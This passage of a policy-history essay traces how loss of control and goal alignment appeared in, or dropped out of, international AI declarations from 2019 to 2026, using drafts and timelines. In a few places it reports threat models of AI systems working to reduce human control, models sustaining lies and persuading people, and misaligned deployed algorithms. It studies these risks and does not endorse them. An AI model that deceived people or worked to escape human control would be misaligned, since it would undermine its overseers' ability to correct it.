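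Cheung's finding supports part of the government-interest explanation and complicates the rest. If a sense of crisis led the British government to act, then Sunak was not just looking for a subject on which Britain could lead. But a study of one country can't show why other governments, which had read the same headlines, didn't offer to host a summit on AI safety. Sunak's hopes for British technology help to explain the difference. An account based on ideas has more trouble explaining how governments with other plans responded to the sense of crisis.

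### Paris: a new theme and two missing signatures

When France took over the summit series, it changed the theme. Britain had held an "AI Safety Summit", but France called the February 2025 meeting in Paris the "AI Action Summit". In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, calls this perhaps the best illustration of how far policymakers' interest in safety rises and falls. Whittlestone gives several possible reasons, including changes of government, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI, but doesn't choose between them.

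The most quoted words of the summit came from the US vice-president, JD Vance, who said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), Vance also spoke of "hand-wringing about safety". EU governments had the final version of the text a week before he spoke, so his speech probably didn't cause the removal of the language on control, though the dates don't rule out earlier American pressure. France's choice of a broader agenda is a more likely explanation, because it came first.

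The new US administration may still have influenced the drafts. Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024 and took office on 20 January 2025, while delegations were still discussing them. France, as host, may have left out whatever seemed likely to annoy his administration in the hope that the United States would sign, but the United States didn't sign.

Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* reports that the signatories undertook to close gaps in digital access, avoid market concentration, develop AI sustainably and cooperate on regulation, and that Vance rejected this approach to regulation as too pessimistic and restrictive. The statement did not mention losing control of AI, so the American objections were about other things. The refusal to sign shows what kind of international text the new administration disliked, but not who kept loss of control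 out of this one.

Britain's refusal is harder to interpret. Its government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too little with national security. Taken at face value, this is nearly the opposite of the American complaint. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) instead treats the refusal as the most visible part of a turn away from AI safety, as Britain aligned itself with the new American priorities. A year later, Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which doesn't mention national security. This makes Britain's stated reason somewhat less convincing, though a government may find a short, vague text easier to sign than a long one.

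Britain pressed other countries to accept the words "catastrophic harm" in 2023, but it did not get a sentence on loss of control into the 2025 Paris statement. Its governing party had changed in July 2024. Perhaps the new ministers asked for such a sentence and France refused, or perhaps they never asked.

### New Delhi: what the host wanted

India's government stated its aims openly at the start of the summit in February 2026. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said Prime Minister Narendra Modi's vision was to "democratise [AI] technology, deploy it at scale, and make it accessible to all", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Brookings describes the summit, which admitted 300,000 people, as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The first summit had been a closed event about risks.

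In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, Singh explains that India built the summit programme around themes such as skills, inclusion and science, and so prioritised questions that the earlier summits had not. These priorities reflected real concerns in many poorer countries, which worry less about AI escaping control than about never getting to use it, because it costs too much, rich countries regulate access to it, or it works badly in their languages.

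A lot of money was also at stake. Fortune reported that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in Indian AI and related technology over two years. Reliance Industries alone pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had announcements to make.

The desire for growth can't fully explain why the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations differ, however, because Sunak wanted investment too. Sunak presented safety as a reason to bring AI business to Britain, while India's government presented cheap and widespread use as the attraction. To predict a declaration's wording, one needs to know how the host government expected to benefit from the summit's subject, not only that it wanted growth.

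India also wanted as many signatures as possible, which gave it a reason to avoid contentious sentences. It had planned to release the declaration on Friday 20 February but held it back for a day. The minister, Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*.

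### Why the United States signed this time

On the Friday, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day the United States was among the declaration's endorsers. Brookings suggests that these positions are consistent, because Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. The declaration offered plenty of voluntary, non-binding cooperation.

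The United States also had something to gain from India. Kratsios used the summit to promote American chips, cloud services and models to countries that want their own AI. On the same day, the two governments signed a separate declaration promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the supply of computer chips. Refusing to endorse the host's declaration would have been at odds with this effort to work more closely with India.

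Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was harsher, telling the news agency AFP that the American endorsement showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved" rather than one that protects the public. The endorsement does show that the US government was willing to sign the declaration as worded. But China also signed, as did nearly all the governments that had named problems of control at Bletchley, so the approval of American companies can't be their shared reason for signing.

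### The draft of 10 February

The New Delhi declaration, unlike the Paris one, can be compared with a draft. Officials circulated the draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), to EU delegations on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final text.

The paragraph on security is identical in the draft and the final text. The draft already includes the phrases "security aspects" and "industry-led voluntary measures". The changes elsewhere are a few grammar and spelling corrections and a completed list of endorsers.

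So nobody removed a warning about loss of control during the summit, or during the extra day that India spent collecting signatures. Kratsios's speech came ten days too late to affect the wording, and Vance's speech in Paris had also come too late. If any government objected to such a warning, it did so before 10 February.

EU governments may have had the chance to change the draft declaration, because the Council labelled it "revised", which means there was an earlier one. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026), an entry in its register of EU documents, shows that the European Commission's plan to join talks on the declaration went to EU governments in mid-January, for a meeting on 22 January. The revised draft came less than three weeks after that meeting. No earlier draft seems to be public, and neither does any report that governments cut a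 passage on safety.

MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026), published on 20 February, describes a draft before the EU as being about "safe and trustworthy" AI. "Safe" is almost certainly a loose paraphrase of "secure", the word used there in the versions of 10 and 21 February. The article is therefore weak evidence that "safe" was removed before the final declaration, which doesn't contain the word.

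The comparison makes it less likely that a powerful delegation struck out a phrase at the last minute. Two other versions of the government-interest explanation remain possible. India may have started from a text that did not mention risk, and the other governments may not have cared enough to add it. Alternatively, somebody may have cut a mention of risk in January. The first draft would show which of these happened.

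### The warnings available in New Delhi

The drafters had enough material to work with. Models had become far more capable since Bletchley, and in New Delhi Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report, which has a section on loss of control.

Company heads at the summit also made alarming predictions. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected artificial general intelligence within five years, having said five to ten the year before. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that people in the corridors discussed risks, including loss of control, "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks didn't reach the official outcome.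 Brakel campaigns on the subject and naturally met others who worry about it, so the urgency may have been less widespread than it seemed to him.

India's leaders raised the subject of risk in their own speeches. Vaishnaw called for "collective solutions for mitigating risks", and Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*, reports that Modi asked for responsible frameworks for governing AI. Yet the word "risk" doesn't occur in the declaration. At least one of the officials in charge spoke publicly about risks while his government circulated a text that didn't mention them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the language disappeared because officials had stopped worrying.

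The reasons to warn about loss of control had grown since Bletchley, yet the wording moved away from such a warning. The host, its purpose and the US administration had all changed. Together, these facts are the best evidence for the government-interest explanation.

However, the explanation fits partly because it is broad enough to cover a government that fights to remove a phrase, a host that never thinks of including it, and 90 other endorsers that don't bother to ask for it. Only the first would be strong evidence that interests decided the wording. The other two show that nobody's interests favoured the phrase strongly enough to get it included.

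### Whether safety had moved elsewhere

One objection is that the declarations no longer needed to mention loss of control because governments had given the work to specialists. If so, a reader who studies only summit texts will mistake a division of labour for a loss of interest.

A good deal of evidence supports this case. Testing of models grew after 2023. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a position paper from the company Lexsi Labs, reports that the British institute and independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research got more access to leading companies' models before release. The British institute tests models for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and it leads or helps lead many activities of an international network of such institutes, which governments set up in 2024. The OECD runs a scheme, launched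 at the Paris summit, in which AI developers voluntarily report how they manage risks.

But the names of the specialist institutes changed in the same way. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and later that year the United States replaced its own AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Improve the News' *UK*, which summarises the dispute, includes the defence that the new British name is a clearer label for work the institute was already doing, since security had always been among its main concerns. Seth and Sankarapu think that each renaming and each new summit theme had a separate cause, but that all of them moved public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release.

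The company commitments are a weak part of the objection. At New Delhi, AI companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to test those systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Both promises are useful, but neither is about keeping control of an AI system. Perrigo noted that the commitments made no overt mention of the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate action on risk.

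The New Delhi Declaration is even harder to reconcile with a division of labour. Its signatories "take note" of several outside initiatives, including a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a playbook on training workers and an international network of scientific institutions. They could have mentioned the safety institutes' network in one more line. At Seoul in 2024, leaders praised the new institutes, and the next day their ministers described systems evading human oversight, which shows that governments can support specialist work and also issue a public warning.

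The objection is therefore mostly wrong about wording, although it is right about policy. Governments kept funding tests for dangers that their joint public statements no longer mentioned. The government-interest explanation predicts that a government can believe in a danger and pay for research on it, yet prefer not to name it in a text about investment.

### Why no government wanted the language in 2019

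Governments' interests explain the original omission much less well. The 42 governments that adopted the OECD's principles in 2019 might have disliked a sentence on goal alignment because they wanted people to trust AI and companies to invest in it. But Sunak wanted those things too, and he found such language useful. Any of the 42 could have tried in 2019 what Britain tried in 2023.

No government offered to be the home of AI safety regulation before ChatGPT, most likely because few other governments, companies or voters thought then that AI needed it, so the offer wasn't worth making. Governments' interests may therefore explain who took up the subject once it was popular, and who dropped it when they had other things to promote, but they don't explain how it became popular.

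Britain is the clearest example, because the same party governed it from 2010 until 2024. Its ministers were concerned about "non-aligned" AI in 2021 but did little to press other governments on it until ChatGPT was in use around the world.

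## Was the concern absent in 2018–2019, or considered and rejected?

The AI HLEG, the European expert group behind the 2019 guidelines, considered non-aligned AI before British ministers did. Its members wrote about the subject in a draft, argued over it for three more months and then removed most of what they had written. The draft is good evidence because they wrote it four years before ChatGPT, so hindsight can't have influenced it.

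### The passage in the December draft

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for public comment on 18 December 2018. The first chapter ends with a list of five critical concerns. Four are about identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, citizen scoring and lethal autonomous weapons. The members began the fifth, "Potential longer-term concerns", by admitting that it had been "highly controversial" among them and that they had not agreed how worrying it was.

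They wrote that current AI can do only particular tasks and needs trained engineers "to precisely specify its targets". They also saw longer-term dangers that were probably very unlikely but could do very great harm. Their examples were conscious machines, machines that act on their own moral judgements, and a general AI that builds a more powerful successor without supervision. They concluded that people should keep these dangers in mind and spend money on understanding them better.

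The word "alignment" appears in a footnote to the last example. The members warned that such a system "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them". Nobody could be sure that the original goals would survive so much rewriting. They added that this did not yet apply to current systems.

So the drafters knew about the problem, but only in one rather unusual form. In the footnote, the designers give the machine the right values and self-improvement then corrupts them. The power company's repair scheduler never improved itself, and it learned the wrong goal in ordinary training. The members' remark about precisely specified targets doesn't cover that case, and neither does their glossary, which describes AI systems as acting "given a complex goal". An inspector who assumes that engineers always supply the goal has no reason to check what goal the system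 has learned.

The members came closer in one sentence elsewhere in the draft, on human oversight, where they wrote that AI systems must "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". A system that behaves well only while somebody is scoring it would not meet that requirement. But they didn't develop the thought or give it its own entry.

The draft also lists ten requirements, which the group later reduced to seven. Goal alignment was already missing from the ten, while the passage on long-term concerns was still in the text. Removing the passage may explain why the published guidelines contain so little about loss of control as a risk, but it can't explain why goal alignment is missing from the requirements.

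The way the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence compiled its list may partly explain the omission. It took its ethical principles from AI4People, a project that had gathered principles from several earlier documents, sorted them under four headings (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be fair) and added a fifth on explaining how AI works. One of its sources was the Asilomar principles, which include value alignment. The group praised this kind of convergence, but merging lists favours whatever most of them have in common. A principle about machines' goals could disappear under "do no harm" without anybody deciding against it.

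### From a section to a footnote

Klöver and Fanta report that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. They quote neither member and don't say who described the threat. By their account, the section disappeared, leaving only a footnote. According to the footnote, some members saw superintelligence, conscious machines and the like as possible long-term risks, and "many others" found this unrealistic.

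"Completely" is a little too strong. The published guidelines no longer explain how a system might lose alignment, but they still have a short paragraph, with the footnote, that calls for regular assessment of long-term concerns. Keeping that paragraph fits the recollection of Smuha, the group's coordinator, that members disagreed about the examples and not about the need to assess long-term risks.

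Floridi's earlier writing makes the reported threat easier to believe. In a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, he argued that true AI was logically possible but utterly implausible. He and Dignum also co-wrote the AI4People framework, which supplied the principles in the draft's first chapter. If they had walked out, the group would have lost two of the people whose work its ethical principles were based on, so they probably had more influence than two of 52 members normally would.

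Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had pressed for the passage, gave the main account from the losing side. In an article he wrote that week, extracts of which appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they "ignore long-term risks", though he also thought they were the best in the world on the subject. He had conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but he disagreed with people who thought this was a reason to leave them out.

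Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician outside the group who writes about catastrophic risks, commented on the draft in January 2019 and later worked with Metzinger on text for the final version. Häggström (2019) writes in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that they were unsuccessful "as regards what actually ended up in the final version". He doesn't say what the text was about, but he shared Metzinger's disappointment, including the complaint that the substance on long-term risks had been "destroyed".

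Both men had lost an argument, so their descriptions of the winners deserve less weight. But they had little reason to invent the argument, and Smuha, who had no obvious stake in it, confirms that it took place. Any member, including Metzinger, could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but none did.

It is less clear what the objectors rejected. The draft put a worry about machines' goals in the same paragraph as conscious machines and machines with their own morality. Metzinger is a specialist in consciousness, and the footnote on conscious machines warns that they could suffer on a large scale. That footnote might well have put off a reader who had no objection to the footnote on alignment. Smuha recalls fights over general AI and artificial moral agents. None of these accounts describes anybody arguing that a trained system would reliably have the goals its makers intended.

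### The red lines were a separate fight

The group also dropped its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The two deleted items reportedly had different opponents, so the deletions don't fit a single story in which industry cut everything alarming.

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had been responsible for the red lines. They held workshops and came back with research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Company representatives then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, the member from a European consumer organisation, held Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the industry association Digitaleurope chiefly responsible. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines*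 (2019), a statement published the same day as the guidelines, she called the result "a breakthrough", citing the group's diversity.

As Smuha points out, the published text of the guidelines treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and it tells developers not to proceed with a system in its current form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger's conclusion that the guidelines no longer had any non-negotiable principles is therefore not quite right.

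The red lines were no longer prohibitions in the final version, but their subjects remained. Smuha lists covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons among the concerns in that version, and in June 2019 the same group asked the European institutions to explore binding rules on such concerns. The long-term passage, by contrast, lost most of its subject matter.

The motives probably differed as well. A company that sells face recognition has an obvious reason to resist a ban on it. Few European companies stood to lose money in 2019 from a paragraph about self-improving general AI, although some may have disliked the tone. So while industry pressure is a good explanation for what happened to the red lines, it is a poor one for the passage on alignment.

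### What the public asked for

The group had asked the public directly for views on the long-term passage. According to Smuha, the comments contradicted one another most blatantly on general AI and artificial moral agents, so members on either side could find comments that supported their view.

Some commenters disagreed widely about risk in general. The EKD Brussels Office (2019), which represents Germany's Protestant churches, complained that the draft gave concrete examples of AI's opportunities but was vague about its risks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes innovation-friendly policy, called the draft too negative in its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It wanted the group to separate speculative concerns from proven ones and not to "encourage alarmists to delay progress".

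The same think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, came closer to asking for goal alignment than the draft's own list did. It wanted to replace the requirements on transparency and explainability with what it called algorithmic accountability, under which an operator can "verify algorithms work in accordance with its intentions" and correct harmful results. An inspector of the repair scheduler would have needed exactly this ability. The Center also objected to describing AI as designed by humans, because some systems build their models from data with little manual work, but it drew no alarming conclusion from this. Its accountability proposal suggests that goal alignment could have been presented to the group as a routine engineering requirement, without mentioning superintelligence.

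The people who seemed most likely to defend the passage didn't do so in their public submission. They were Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, the two researchers from CSER, Jaan Tallinn's Cambridge centre, who advised the group. Their *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* praised the requirements on robustness and safety and asked the group to keep them distinct from the others. Most of the rest was about criminals, terrorists and rogue states. It recommended formal verification (proving mathematically that a system will operate as intended), "red teams" of security experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and monitoring of AI hardware, talent and data.

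They didn't mention general AI, self-improvement or alignment with human values, though they did write that the "robot apocalypse" story had obvious shortcomings. Perhaps they thought that practical advice would be better received, or left the long-term passage to Tallinn. They may also have thought that misuse over the next five years was more urgent, since they had just co-written a long report about it. In any case, the written arguments for keeping the passage were weaker than the presence of such people around the group would suggest.

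### Officials who had already raised the subject

Governments had discussed loss of control well before the AI HLEG met. In October 2016 the Obama administration published a report on the future of AI that considered whether superintelligent machines might escape human control. The report forecast that general AI was at least decades away and concluded that such fears should have little effect on current policy. It described dealing with the smaller risks AI already posed, and funding research on the larger ones, as the best preparation. A federal research plan from the same month listed value alignment and the safety of self-improving systems among the topics that needed work.

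The American writers knew the argument, judged the danger remote and left it to researchers, more or less as the European experts did later. The House of Lords committee reached much the same view in 2018.

Chinese institutions were just as aware of the subject. The Beijing AI Principles, which a government-backed research academy published with universities and companies in May 2019, encouraged continuing research on the risks of general AI and superintelligence. Britain's 2021 strategy took the danger of non-aligned general AI more seriously than the American report had but, like that report, called it a long-term risk.

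The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018), which advises the European Commission, came nearer to the problem when it described systems already in use. It wrote that many so-called autonomous systems enter the world unsupervised and may do things "not foreseen by their human designers or owners". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that engineers precisely specify what AI does, though it doesn't amount to goal alignment, since bad data or a simple fault can also make a system surprise its owner. The AI HLEG's members can't have missed the statement, because a representative of the ethics group presented it at their first meeting in June 2018, and Smuha describes it as their first theoretical input.

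### How the episode bears on the four explanations

Ignorance is the easiest explanation to rule out in the European case, because the drafters had published a footnote about AI losing alignment.

This evidence supports the capability explanation most. "Unrealistic" is a judgement about what machines would be able to do, and the members recorded it in April 2019, long before they needed an excuse for leaving out loss of control. It was an easy judgement to make when the most talked-about language model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced that February.

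Still, people sometimes call a danger unrealistic mainly because they object to the attention it takes from present harms. A better test would be to ask the same objectors again after GPT-4. If they doubted the danger because models were weak, many of them should have changed their minds by 2023, as Hinton and Bengio did. If most of them still found the danger unrealistic, as Yann LeCun did, the choice of members mattered more than the state of the technology.

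The expert-group explanation also holds in a narrower form. Under a consensus rule, two respected members who were ready to leave could outweigh several who wanted to keep the passage. If two other people had held those seats, the published guidelines might well have included a page on AI that loses alignment. But that page would still have been about the distant future, and nothing in the draft suggests that its supporters meant to add an eighth requirement.

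In 2019, Metzinger argued for the passage from inside the group, with an outside mathematician helping him write text, and he lost. A lack of advocacy could still explain the omission if the pressure was too weak, and the CSER submission's failure to raise the issue supports that. But the pressure was weak partly by the advocates' own choice, since the group had invited comments on exactly this subject.

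None of these accounts describes a government or the European Commission asking for the cut. The Commission wanted people to adopt AI, and the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence wrote in its draft that trust would help with this. Metzinger went further and described the talk of trustworthy AI as decoration for "a large-scale investment strategy". Members could easily see what would please the Commission without being told. But the incentive to please it applied to every risk in the document, and the group still published warnings about citizen scoring and autonomous weapons.

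### How far the European case speaks for the OECD

There is no comparable account of how the OECD arrived at its principles. Its Recommendation has no footnote recording that some of its experts thought the others' concerns unrealistic. They may have had the same argument in private, or the subject may never have come up. The US government knew of the concern, having discussed it in a 2016 publication. But that doesn't show whether the next administration's delegates remembered it when the United States signed, or what the other 41 governments knew.

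Both texts assume that people set an AI system's goals. The OECD wrote of "human-defined objectives" and the Europeans of targets that engineers "precisely specify". As far as anyone has reported, the OECD's experts had no Metzinger passage to dispute, yet they also left out goal alignment. This makes it less likely that the threat from Dignum and Floridi kept it off the European list. A simpler explanation is that both groups thought of AI as a tool whose goal comes from its maker, and dismissed any exception as science fiction. The groups weren't fully independent, since many of the same European governments were involved in both and their members probably read much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be.

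## What came first in 2023

More than four years passed between the European guidelines and the Bletchley Declaration. Britain wrote most of the official papers that led up to the declaration, and their dates help show which of the supposed causes came early enough to matter.

| Date | Event | Official words on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | – |
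| 22 March | Open letter asks for a pause in training | – |
| 29 March | British white paper on AI regulation | "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies | "existential threats" |
| 30 May | Researchers and executives sign the extinction statement | – |
| 7 June | Britain announces the summit | A reference to the experts' warning of the week before |
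| June | Ian Hogarth takes over the AI taskforce | – |
| 25 September | Britain sets the summit's scope | "Loss of control risks" |
| 16 October | Draft of the declaration | AI systems that may "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" |
| 25 October | British discussion paper on frontier AI | A section headed "Loss of control" |
| 1 November | Governments agree the Bletchley Declaration | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
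| 2 November | Britain's summary as chair | Loss of control among the "particularly pressing" harms |

### March: a low-probability risk

In its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the British government gave regulators five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It based them on the OECD's principles, and neither list includes goal alignment. The government wanted systems to "reliably function as intended", but it explained this in terms of security, testing and technical standards. Its six hypothetical examples of harm include a deepfake, a biased credit check and a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, but none involves a system escaping control.

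The government came closer to the subject when it defined AI. It wrote that AI systems adapt, because they learn from data, and that some act without a person's continuing control. Together these traits can make a system's outputs hard to "explain, predict, or control". But here the government worried mainly about who would be responsible for a bad medical or legal decision. It also wrote that a system may pursue "a certain goal" by means that nobody programmed or foresaw. On this view, only the means can surprise people, and they still set the goal, as in the OECD's phrase "human-defined objectives".

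A box on risk assessment lists existential risks as an example of high-impact, low-probability dangers that a central government team would monitor. So ministers knew of the danger in March 2023.

### May and June: existential threats

Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* called this the first time the prime minister had publicly acknowledged such a threat. His government had used the word "existential" eight weeks earlier, but in a box in a white paper, which far fewer people read. The companies were party to the joint statement, so officials may not have chosen the phrase alone.

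Ritchie and colleagues report that the company heads argued that month that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI, but in the joint statement Sunak is the one who calls Britain "well placed to lead the international discussion". A House of Lords committee had already proposed in 2018 that Britain hold a global summit on the ethical use of AI in London by the end of 2019, but no government had acted on the proposal.

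When Britain announced the summit on 7 June, in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, it cited the "dozens of leading experts" who had just compared AI's dangers to pandemics and nuclear weapons. Ministers evidently found the extinction statement useful, but it may not have prompted the summit, since eight days is a short time to plan one and clear it with allies.

Neither the May statement nor the June announcement mentions loss of control, though this may only be because they are short. "Existential threat" also means something different from loss of control. It describes how bad an outcome could be, so it would include a pandemic that terrorists designed with AI's help. Loss of control is one way of reaching such an outcome.

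### September: one of two subjects

The government set out the summit's scope on 25 September in *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It chose two categories of risk. One was misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions". (The government revised the page on 31 October, at least to report on events that had taken place by then, so some of the wording may be later.)

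The British government left misinformation, bias and job losses to existing international bodies, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, because it wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative". This supports the view that Britain was looking for a subject that nobody else had taken up. The government published this reason five weeks before the declaration, so it does not have to be inferred from the declaration's wording. But it explains only why Britain avoided the older subjects, not why it chose loss of control instead.

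No company released a clearly stronger model than GPT-4 between the June announcement and the September paper, but new people began working on the subject in government. Hogarth hired researchers for the taskforce, and Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, the prime minister's representatives, began talks with countries and companies. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, consulted more than 50 experts on frontier AI between April and September, according to the UK government.

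The expert-group explanation predicts this order of events. The pause letter had already used "loss of control" in March, so the newcomers didn't need to supply the phrase. More likely they supplied the judgement that the subject deserved the same prominence as terrorism and cyber attacks. Publishing the minutes from that summer would settle whether they did.

### October: a section on loss of control

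A week before the summit, Britain published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that says much more about loss of control than any of the earlier texts. *Frontier AI* covers both the passive kind, in which people hand over decisions until taking them back becomes too difficult, and the active kind, in which AI systems work to reduce people's control. It also says that the passive kind would make the active kind easier.

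The paper gave much the same conditions for a catastrophe as Yoshua Bengio's later international reports: an AI system would need the ability, the disposition, and some control over something important, such as military or financial systems. (Bengio was one of the eight experts who commented on the paper.) The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from unintended goals, since many different goals would be easier for a system to achieve with less human control over it.

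The government found only "early signs" of the relevant abilities. Language models could keep up a lie in simple games, and the larger ones lied more persuasively. In one study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a model that favoured one view, and many moved towards that view. No system could yet copy itself and keep running on its own.

The government also wrote that organisations were already using misaligned systems, citing recommendation algorithms that increase people's consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. The first is a fair example, quite like the power company's scheduler, because the system scores well without doing what people wanted. A wrong diagnosis, however, may just be a mistake by a system with the right goal.

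The government defined alignment in the glossary as ensuring that a system's "goals and behaviours are in line with human values and intentions". This is close to the property missing from the 2019 lists. But the government said the paper containing this glossary was not its policy, and it did not add alignment to the white paper's five principles.

The paper also records that experts disagreed. "Many experts" thought loss of control very unlikely, and some critics of the idea thought it distracted from present harms. Others, also described as "many experts", thought it a real possibility that could be permanent and catastrophic. The government gave no numbers for either side and called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

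The European experts were split in much the same way in 2019 and cut most of their passage, while the British officials printed a whole section and noted the objections. The Europeans needed everyone's agreement, whereas the reviewers of the British discussion paper only commented on it. So disagreement among experts was not enough on its own to keep the subject out of an official text.

### The draft and the final declaration

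The declaration itself needed everyone's agreement. Milligan and Deutsch reported on a draft dated 16 October that Britain had circulated to the attending countries. The passages they quoted can be compared with the final text.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risks | "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
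| Control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of that harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Systems whose developers bear special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

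Most of the changes make the text milder. The final text replaced "dangerous" with "significant" or "harmful" and dropped the mention of AI systems that seek influence. It kept "catastrophic", the word Sunak had pressed other countries to accept. On the scale used earlier for the summit texts, the draft would score 3, while the final text scores 2.

The final wording is better in one respect, because it mentions "alignment with human intent". The draft sentence describes a system that seeks influence, but not what is wrong with its goals. The power company's scheduler pursued a goal its owners didn't intend, but never tried to gain influence over anybody. The final phrase therefore describes its fault better, even though the declaration's passage on control is mainly about frontier AI.

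The stronger phrase almost certainly came from Britain. In its discussion paper of 25 October, the government wrote that some experts feared future systems would "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", the same words as the draft. It added that this was contested. Britain had therefore not given up the idea nine days after circulating the draft.

The phrase "loss of control" follows a similar pattern. Britain used it in the scope paper, the discussion paper and the chair's summary, all of which it could issue without other countries' consent. It also gave the subject its own session on the first day, according to *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). The jointly agreed declaration uses only the milder phrase "issues of control". But that phrase was already in the draft of 16 October, so either Britain had chosen it with other governments in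 mind or an earlier round of talks had produced it.

Models did not improve noticeably between 16 October and 1 November, and Britain's advisers and the campaigners were the same people. The main difference was that other governments had more time to respond to the text. The comparison is therefore some of the best evidence that negotiation affects how strongly a declaration describes the danger. It is much weaker evidence about why the declaration mentioned the danger at all, since the host's draft already did.

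### Who asked for softer words

No public account identifies who wanted the change. The European Commission probably did not oppose the subject, because it had asked for a focus on advanced systems and loss of control, in line with the EU's AI legislation. It could still have preferred less dramatic wording.

Britain had good reason to accept changes from almost anyone, since it wouldn't have wanted to lose a signature over a verb. China's attendance was uncertain, and Ritchie and colleagues report that Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. The National reported in the same week as the draft that Germany's chancellor was expected to stay away and that Downing Street was playing down doubts about who would come. None of this shows that China, Germany or anyone else objected to the verb.

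British officials may also have softened the text themselves. They were about to publish a paper calling this danger contested, and could have noticed that the text would have 28 governments assert what only some experts believed. A marked-up draft with each delegation's comments would show who softened it.

The discussion at the summit was less restrained than the declaration. In its summary as chair, the UK government reported a suggestion that AI in critical infrastructure should have "an infallible off-switch". It also reported that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and that some thought the effects on democracy, human rights and equality might be just as urgent.

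### Which causes came early enough

Whether the events of 2023 pass the hoop test on timing depends on which effect they are meant to explain. They all came too late to explain why a British government text first named the risk. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* had mentioned "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" in September 2021, before ChatGPT, the open letters, Hogarth's taskforce and Sunak's premiership.

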